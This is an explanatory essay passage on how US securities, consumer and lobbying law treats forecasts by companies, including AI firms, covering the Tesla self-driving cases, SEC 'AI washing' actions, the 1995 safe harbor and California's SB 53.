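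In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with insider trading, alleging that he used confidential company information to make more than $1.2 million by betting on search trends on Polymarket, a prediction market (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026). Google said that he had used a tool open to all its employees (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

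An insider's secret trade may be the most honest forecast a company produces, because the insider is trying to profit from being right. The trade also makes the market price more accurate. But if outsiders expect to lose to insiders, they will stop trading, and the market will have less money to correct manipulation. Where insider trading is banned, an employee of an AI company who refuses to bet on its forecast may be following the rules.

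### When a forecast is fraud under US law

Investors who sue over a statement under the main US antifraud rule have to show that it was false or misleading and important to investors, that the speaker meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless, and that the statement caused their loss. A forecast isn't false just because the event it predicted didn't happen.

In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court explained that an opinion can be false or misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The first of these is strategic misreporting in the sense used here. A sincere motivated belief usually doesn't create liability, unless the speaker hides how weak its basis is. Courts also dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable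 investor to rely on.

A 1995 law created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which are a company's stated predictions or plans. Investors can't win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove the speaker knew it was false. In the federal courts that cover California, meaningful warnings can protect even a forecast the speaker didn't believe. The safe harbor doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from bringing its own case.

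The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports, according to PolicyRisk's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. The statute, published by govinfo, also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. This matters for AI companies in different ways:

| Company and situation | Statutory safe harbor | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
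| OpenAI, still private | No | Honest opinions; warnings, under a court-made rule |
| Anthropic, statements connected with its 2026 share offering | No | The same |
| Anthropic, ordinary forecasts since it began filing regular reports | Yes, with the usual exceptions | The same |

Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that the court-made "bespeaks caution" rule protects both public and private companies if they give sufficient warnings and don't intend to deceive. The exclusion of share offerings therefore matters less than it seems to. Still, investors who bought in the offering can sue Anthropic over an important false statement in its S-1 without proving intent.

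Other rules limit what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May that he would welcome changing these rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Looser rules could let AI companies make more optimistic forecasts when they have the most to gain from them.

### The cases against Tesla

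Tesla's missed dates have produced several legal cases, which show how these rules work in practice.

| Case | What it is about | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' suit in California | Safety, capability and timeline claims, 2019–2023 | Dismissed; investors lost their appeal and a request for a rehearing |
| Investors' suit in Texas | Self-driving and robotaxi claims, 2023–2025 | Tesla asked for dismissal in April 2026 |
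| Customers' suit in California | Claims that cars had the hardware for full self-driving | Pending, but without permission to sue as a class |
| California DMV case | The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" | Violation found; Tesla avoided suspension and sued the DMV |

The California investors lost mainly because they couldn't show what Musk believed. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges held that at least four of his eight statements about timelines were clearly opinions, and that the investors hadn't adequately alleged that he didn't honestly believe them. The judges considered Tesla's statements to the DMV, but noted that Tesla had never told the regulator the timeline was impossible. They also said that Musk's financial motive wasn't enough to show intent, and that Tesla's repeated warnings of delay were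 evidence against intent.

The investors needed evidence that Tesla didn't believe its own forecasts, but under the 1995 law plaintiffs generally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge rules their complaint strong enough to proceed. The Ninth Circuit refused a rehearing, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January. In the Texas suit, Tesla argues that it has already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

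Consumer law can also create liability for sincere mistakes, because some legal claims depend mainly on whether a reasonable buyer would have been misled. In August 2025 a judge allowed thousands of California customers to sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, but not over Musk's forecast of a drive across the country. Tushnet (2025), in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, explains that the hardware claim was on Tesla's website for years, while Musk made the forecast only four times and one of his tweets got about 300 responses.

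On 16 October 2026, appeal judges threw out her order because the customers couldn't show that all of them had seen the hardware claim either (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The judges didn't rule on whether the claim was false. But without a class action, few people will hire a lawyer to recover the roughly $8,000 they paid for the software.

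The DMV had more success because it challenged how Tesla described its existing cars. An administrative judge found that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence by dropping the name from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". Tesla then sued the DMV over the ruling, KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported.

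A case against General Motors also depended on statements about the present. The judge dismissed many of the investors' claims, but at first allowed those about statements that GM's Cruise taxis were already good enough to run as a business. The case was later dismissed, according to Paul Weiss (2026), the law firm that defended GM.

### "AI washing"

The SEC has had its clearest successes against companies that lied about what their AI could already do, a practice it calls "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the purchases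 by hand.

In these cases investigators could check a statement against how the product worked at the time, but nobody can check a claim that AGI will arrive by 2029 in this way. A company could still commit fraud by inventing the test results on which it based such a forecast.

### Forecasts made to legislators

A company that gives Congress an inflated estimate of what a bill will cost faces much less legal risk, because courts have broadly interpreted the constitutional right to petition the government. In a 1961 case the US Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken competition law by campaigning for rules against truckers, even though their publicity was deceptive. Lobbying laws require companies to report whom they pay and how much they spend, but don't require their forecasts to be accurate.

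Lying under oath can be a crime, as can making knowingly false statements in a congressional investigation. But prosecutors would have to prove that the witness didn't believe the forecast. If an estimate depends on an openly stated assumption, as the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado did, there may be no false statement.

California's SB 53 goes further for one kind of claim. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A sincere but unreasonable forecast could therefore break the law, which is unusual. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Keeping exaggeration under five points would take a penalty of ten times the company's stake, which is far more than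 $1 million for a company with billions at stake.

### What each tool can reach

| Tool | Lies | Motivated beliefs | Vague claims | Distant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Deters them if the penalty is large beside the stake | Reveals errors over many forecasts | Can't score them | Can't score them for years |
| Public bets | Deter them if the sum matters to the speaker | Make overconfident people lose money | Force precise wording | Tie up money; fail for extinction |
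| Prediction markets | Let others bet against them | Let others bet against them | Need precise wording | Work badly unless stakes earn interest |
| Securities law | Reaches them with proof of disbelief | Rarely reaches them | Treats many as puffery | Often protects them if they carry warnings |
| Consumer law | Reaches them | Can reach them | Can reach misleading product names | Reaches them only if they helped to sell something |
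| Rules on lobbying and testimony | Reach some knowing falsehoods | Don't reach them | Don't reach them | Rarely reach them |

Tougher penalties would deter some lies, but they would also discourage honest forecasts. Suppose a company believes it has a 60% chance of meeting a deadline. If it says so and misses, it faces a one in five chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million. An honest forecast then has an expected cost of $800,000, which the company can avoid by saying only that it "could" meet the deadline. Investors wouldn't learn the 60% estimate, and the company would still get most of the publicity.

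Penalising forecasts that don't come true would especially discourage warnings, because an honest warning of an unlikely disaster usually doesn't come true. AI shares fell after Amodei's essay in September, so under such a law shareholders could have sued over it. Employees like Hubinger, who have much less money for lawyers than their companies, would probably be the first to stop giving numbers.

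Regulators can avoid much of this by penalising false evidence instead of missed dates. A company that honestly forecast AGI by 2029 would owe nothing if AGI arrived in 2035. But it would be liable if it had told investors that its research pointed to 2029 while hiding an internal estimate of 2040.
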